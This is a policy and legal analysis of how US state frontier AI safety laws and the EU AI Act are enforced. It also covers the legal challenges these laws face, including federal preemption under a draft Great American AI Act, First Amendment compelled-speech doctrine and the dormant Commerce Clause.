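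The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also using an older law that bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Reports that the FTC was expanding an investigation emerged the day before California announced its subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

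The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It typically obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. But an order can last 20 years and require outside assessments, which may trouble a developer more than a $1 million fine.

The new laws are still useful alongside the older ones because a deception case requires a specific statement to compare with what the company did, and the state laws require large developers to make such statements. If a developer promises a test in its framework and claims in a transparency report that it ran the test, those documents could be useful evidence for the FTC or Florida, even though neither can enforce the California Act.

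### Unenforceable, or too early to tell?

Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, called OpenAI's alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the Act requires so little. A company must choose its own safety plan, follow it and tell the truth about it. Critics can reasonably conclude that the law is unenforceable if officials can't enforce even that. The company writes the rule, holds most of the evidence and can claim the rule was ambiguous. After more than 11 months, the state has announced no penalty under the Act.

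The lack of penalties is weak evidence on its own. Investigations are usually confidential, and complex ones take time. The EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, but Ireland's regulator did not fine a large technology company under it until December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000. New York's and Illinois's laws are not yet in force, and California's first yearly reports on incidents and whistleblowers are not due until January 2027.

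Some of these problems should ease with time. Officials will gain experience, employees will learn where to report, and a first judgment could settle what counts as a violation. Even now, the state could prove that a company skipped a test if its framework included a firm commitment to run it and an insider came forward.

But the critics are right that "where appropriate" is not a firm commitment and that California has no right to inspect a model. Waiting will not change either fact, so legislators or rulemakers would have to. New York is more likely to act quickly, because DIGIT can require additional information without a new statute. DIGIT would find it harder to set minimum safety standards with that power, since the Act describes it in terms of reporting and publication.

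### What the European AI Office can do

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mostly through its AI Office. They began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. The Commission said that during the first year it would work with signatories of the Code of Practice and treat them as acting in good faith even if they had not yet met every commitment.

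If the company that skipped the volunteer study also sold its model in Europe, the AI Office could first demand the relevant documents. If those did not show whether the company had complied, the office could test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, possibly with access to the source code. The evaluators could then find out whether the model helps novices, which California would not need to determine in its case over the skipped study.

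The Commission can also require a provider to comply with the Act. It can require the provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about that risk. It can restrict a model's availability or have the provider withdraw or recall it, although a recall would achieve much less for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. No agency in the three American states has powers comparable to the Commission's under the current frontier AI laws.

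Besides reports from whistleblowers, the AI Office can receive complaints against a model's provider from companies that build products on the model, and alerts about dangerous models from the AI Act's independent scientific panel. The provider can offer binding commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which may produce a result sooner than a long dispute over a fine.

Fines are likely to be slower. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow it to respond. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. The AI Office has had its powers for only four months, and models that were on the European market before August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027.

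## Legal challenges: federal preemption, free speech and interstate commerce

A developer accused of breaking one of the state laws can argue that the law is invalid because federal law overrides it, because it violates the developer's freedom of speech, or because it regulates business beyond the state's borders. No court has yet decided whether the California, New York or Illinois Act is valid. Under current law, the free-speech argument is the greatest threat to these Acts, though Congress could override much of all three by passing a statute.

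### Why an executive order cannot displace a state law

The US Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by declaring that states may not regulate a subject. Courts also infer preemption if nobody could obey both the federal and the state law, if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose, or if Congress has regulated a field so fully that it left no room for state law.

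An executive order instructs federal officials. It can displace state law only if Congress has given the president or an agency that power, and Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI safety. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 that December, eight days before Governor Hochul signed the first version of the New York Act. The order, in Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complains that state laws sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". It directs:

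- the Justice Department to set up a task force that will challenge state AI laws in court;
- the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and to make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money;
- the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws;
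- White House advisers to draft a preemptive federal framework for Congress to enact.

By June 2026, only the Justice Department had met the order's 11 March deadline, and Commerce had published neither its list nor its funding notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) reports that two members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, had asked Commerce in February to put the New York Act on the list.

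The funding threat and the FCC standard both depend on powers that Congress may not have granted. Congress sets the conditions on federal grants, and courts have often stopped presidents from adding their own. The FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, which does not obviously include how a company tests an AI model. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's blanket ban on state net-neutrality rules because Congress had not given the agency the authority to impose one.

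The federal government does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws. Its first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law came in April, when it joined xAI's suit against Colorado, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument would not apply to the frontier laws, which do not regulate discrimination. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the federal complaint does not mention effects on interstate commerce, although the order includes objections to them.

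### The Great American AI Act

Unlike the president, Congress could preempt state AI laws. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override state laws on AI development for three years. That idea had already brought Trahan considerable criticism, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

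In exchange, the draft would create federal duties similar to those in state laws. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that large frontier developers would have to write and carry out plans for addressing risks before releasing new models. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) also lists whistleblower protections among the draft's provisions, along with requirements involving independent verification organisations, which would bring outside audits under federal law.

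The ban's reach would depend on the wording of the draft's Section 121, which eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) quotes as barring state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. A rule on how a company secures unreleased model weights regulates development on almost any reading. A transparency report requirement is less clear, because it applies only when a developer deploys a model, and a state could argue that deployment is a separate activity. Negligence and consumer protection law would probably survive, since neither is specific to AI.

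If the ban took effect on 1 July 2027 and covered the whole Illinois Act, it would delay the state's framework and audit duties from January 2028 to at least July 2030. They could then take effect without a new vote in Illinois, because preemption makes a state law unenforceable but does not repeal it.

The draft is not law, and its sponsors had not formally introduced it when DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) described it in June. Any bill that this Congress does not pass will lapse on 3 January 2027. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

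### Following a federal rule in place of the state's

California's legislators prepared for a federal incident-reporting system by letting developers use it to satisfy the state's requirement. The procedure has several steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services finds a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter.
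2. The office adopts a regulation designating that federal standard.
3. A developer tells the office that it intends to follow the federal standard.
4. From then on, the developer complies with California's incident-reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard.

If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates the California Act, so the state's attorney general could seek a penalty even if no federal official acted. This matters most for guidance documents, which often have no penalties of their own. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent.

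The federal standard does not have to require developers to report to California. A developer could report a dangerous loss of control to a federal agency without telling the state, and California's yearly summary of incidents might then omit it. New York has a similar clause but requires the developer to send the state copies of its federal filings.

The same federal rule might also qualify in one state but not in another. A ten-day federal deadline for ordinary incident reports, for example, would be stricter than California's 15 days but looser than New York's 72 hours.

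These clauses cover only incident reports. A developer that followed a federal rule on safety frameworks would still have to meet each state's framework requirement unless Congress preempted it.

### How courts judge compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts apply, and the choice of test often decides the case.

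| Test | Typical use | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate the content of non-commercial speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Factual disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome |

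The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this, because an advertiser has little First Amendment interest in withholding plain facts about what it sells.

The Court limited the *Zauderer* doctrine in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed crisis pregnancy centres, which generally oppose abortion, to tell patients about state-funded services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, partly because abortion is a controversial topic.

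The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), blocking a law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech, misinformation and other categories chosen by the state. The judges suggested that California could require companies to publish their existing moderation policies, but it could not make them take positions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". Scientific disagreement can also make a disclosure too controversial for *Zauderer*. The court has rejected cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger.

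### xAI's suit over training data

The first major legal challenge to a California AI disclosure law concerns a different statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued just before the law took effect in January 2026, arguing that it compelled speech, destroyed the value of the company's trade secrets and was unconstitutionally vague.

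On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He thought the summaries were likely to be commercial speech because they help customers compare models. xAI had argued that the law was really aimed at bias in training data, but Bernal found nothing in the text about bias.

The ruling was a qualified win for California. Judge Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer*, noting that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He also wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later in the case.

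xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In its July brief, described in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California called the required summaries "classic commercial speech". The Institute for Law & AI reports that xAI wants courts to confine *Zauderer* to preventing deception in advertising, or to speech that proposes a transaction. Free-speech advocates are not all on the company's side. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief for greater transparency, which Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises.

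Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine the frontier laws too. The headline overstates the immediate effect, because Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has applied *Zauderer* beyond deceptive advertising since 2001, when it upheld Vermont's labeling requirement for light bulbs containing mercury. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, has been less favorable to regulators. In 2006 it struck down a state requirement to put an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, because the label expressed a subjective judgement.

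### The climate ruling and what it means for risk reports

The Ninth Circuit's 9 November 2026 decision in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* may matter more to the frontier laws than the xAI case has so far. Business groups challenged two California climate laws, and the judges did not treat all the disclosures alike, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains.

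Companies must still report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court held that these reports were commercial speech and that the requirement probably survived intermediate scrutiny. But it applied strict scrutiny to the requirements that companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions and publish assessments of the financial risks they face from climate change, and found that both probably failed. The ruling is preliminary, and the panel was divided. WilmerHale expects further review (*Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026).

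**Model facts.** Disclosing a model's release date, languages and types of output seems much like disclosing a factory's emissions. These are facts about the company's own product, which a customer might use to choose between models. The rules on intended uses and restrictions mostly make a developer publish terms it already has, which the judges in *X Corp.* suggested a state could require. These duties should survive either of the more lenient tests.

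The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are much more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. The court that ruled in November objected that the climate-risk law required companies to predict uncertain events and judge how to respond, within a framework set by the state. A frontier developer must similarly assess whether its model could contribute to mass deaths, using the state's definition of a catastrophic risk.

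An earlier case is just as much of a problem for California. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a law that required online businesses to report on the risks their products posed to children. The businesses had to give those reports to the attorney general on request, and the law kept them confidential. Courts may therefore block a law that requires risk reports even if the reports are kept from the public.

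California's best answer is that the climate-risk law concerned how the outside world might affect companies' finances, while the frontier law concerns what developers' own products can do. Under the frontier law, a developer also chooses its own risk thresholds and can conclude that its model is safe. The difference is real, but the children's law also concerned companies' own products. Catastrophic risk is also less closely tied to a sale than most product hazards are. For example, a bank buying a coding assistant may not care whether the same model could help a stranger make a nerve agent.

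A court could distinguish test results, such as "Volunteers using the model completed 35% of the steps", from opinions about them, such as "We consider the remaining risk acceptable". Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, connect them to products, and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. Following that advice would make the laws easier to defend, but officials also need to know why a developer judged a worrying result safe enough.

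Even intermediate scrutiny requires evidence that disclosure works. According to WilmerHale, the court in the climate case credited studies finding that mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. Nobody has comparable figures for frontier AI. Under strict scrutiny, California could point to an interest in preventing mass deaths, which is stronger than an interest in informing investors, but it would still have to explain why less restrictive measures would not be enough.

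The November court suggested regulating emissions directly as one alternative. By the same logic, a state might be free to require safety tests or ban a dangerous release, because those rules regulate what a company does, but not to make the company write about its risks. Developers that used the First Amendment to defeat disclosure requirements could then face laws like the one Newsom vetoed in 2024.

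The Constitution does not protect misleading advertising, so California can penalise a developer that lies about safety tests to win customers. Its ban on false statements is harder to defend when applied to interviews or testimony to legislators. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about receiving military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. California's ban is narrower, because it covers only material statements on defined subjects and exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Even so, a judge might limit it to statements that could mislead customers, investors or regulators.

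If a court struck down the requirement for risk summaries, the rest of the California Act could remain in force because it has a severability clause, under which courts are to keep the valid parts of a statute. The incident reporting requirement would be among the easier parts to defend in court, since incident reports go to an official and mostly describe what happened.

### Pork, vaping liquid and developers in other states

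The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. This rule is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small enclosures. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the ban mostly affected farms elsewhere. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders. They did not claim that California was favouring its own farmers.

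All nine justices rejected that as a general rule, because many ordinary state laws affect behaviour elsewhere. The Court also rejected, by five votes to four, the producers' claim that the law's costs outweighed its benefits. But six justices accepted that a court can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive relative to its local benefits.

That leaves little room for challenging the frontier laws. All three apply the same rules to local and outside developers, and most of the companies that California regulates are headquartered in the state. A large developer's paperwork, estimated earlier at $2 million a year, costs very little compared with a frontier training run, and a judge would have to weigh that cost against the chance of preventing a catastrophe.

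Perault and Ramaswamy take a stricter view of state power in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They argue that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders, and that Congress's failure to act does not entitle states to fill the gap with sweeping laws. This division of labour is coherent as policy but hard to reconcile with constitutional law after *Ross*, in which the justices allowed a state to set conditions that changed production across the country.

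However, California's pork law regulated pork sold in the state, whereas several duties in the frontier laws do not depend on a sale, and this difference could matter. Suppose a developer in Texas trains a frontier model, uses it only inside the company and has no customers or staff in California. As worded, the California Act would still seem to require summaries of any internal-use risk assessments. The developer would have a strong argument that California has no authority to regulate it. New York's law avoids this problem because it covers only models with some connection to the state, and a court could interpret the California Act as having a similar limit.

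The most serious Commerce Clause argument against any of the three laws is probably the one against Illinois's yearly audit requirement. In 2017 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, struck down Indiana rules that dictated how factories in other states made and secured vaping liquid sold in Indiana. Illinois's requirement somewhat resembles those rules, because it makes a San Francisco company have its internal controls audited. The argument is weaker now because *Ross* later undercut the Seventh Circuit's reasoning, and also because an auditor mostly checks a company against its own promises.

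### Fifty rulebooks or one

Opponents of state regulation also make a practical argument that does not depend on winning in court. In a letter to the Commerce Department published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, members of Congress warned of a "patchwork of conflicting, burdensome, and imprudent state regulations". The sponsors of the Great American AI Act argue more mildly that AI risks cross state lines, so people's protection should not depend on where they live.

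The three states' laws already duplicate some requirements. From January 2027, a large developer will have to report a single critical safety incident to all three states, including two separate offices in Illinois. On the default schedules, it will also send 12 internal-use summaries a year to the three states. New York requires more detail in the framework, Illinois requires an audit, and both require ownership statements, on different schedules.

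These three laws do not conflict, because a company can obey all of them by meeting the earliest deadline and writing one framework to the most detailed standard. They also define a frontier model and a catastrophic risk in nearly identical terms. For the few companies covered, the strictest version of each duty already works much like a national standard, and anyone in the country can read the published frameworks. CSIS suggests that the modest state laws could serve as the blueprint for a federal one.

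This informal standard lasts only as long as the states agree. AB 1, introduced in California in December, would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations. A well-funded developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations could then face evaluators in its offices under California law but have no obligations under New York's or Illinois' law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly passing AI laws six months after Trump's order.

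A federal statute could restore uniformity, but its effect would depend on whether Congress set a floor or a ceiling. With a floor, every developer would owe the same basic duties, but states could add others, so some differences would remain. A ceiling would remove those differences but would also stop states from trying stricter rules, such as those Illinois has adopted on audits. The three-year limit in the Great American AI Act is a compromise that would give developers a single set of rules for that period, after which Congress would have to decide whether the rules were good enough to keep.
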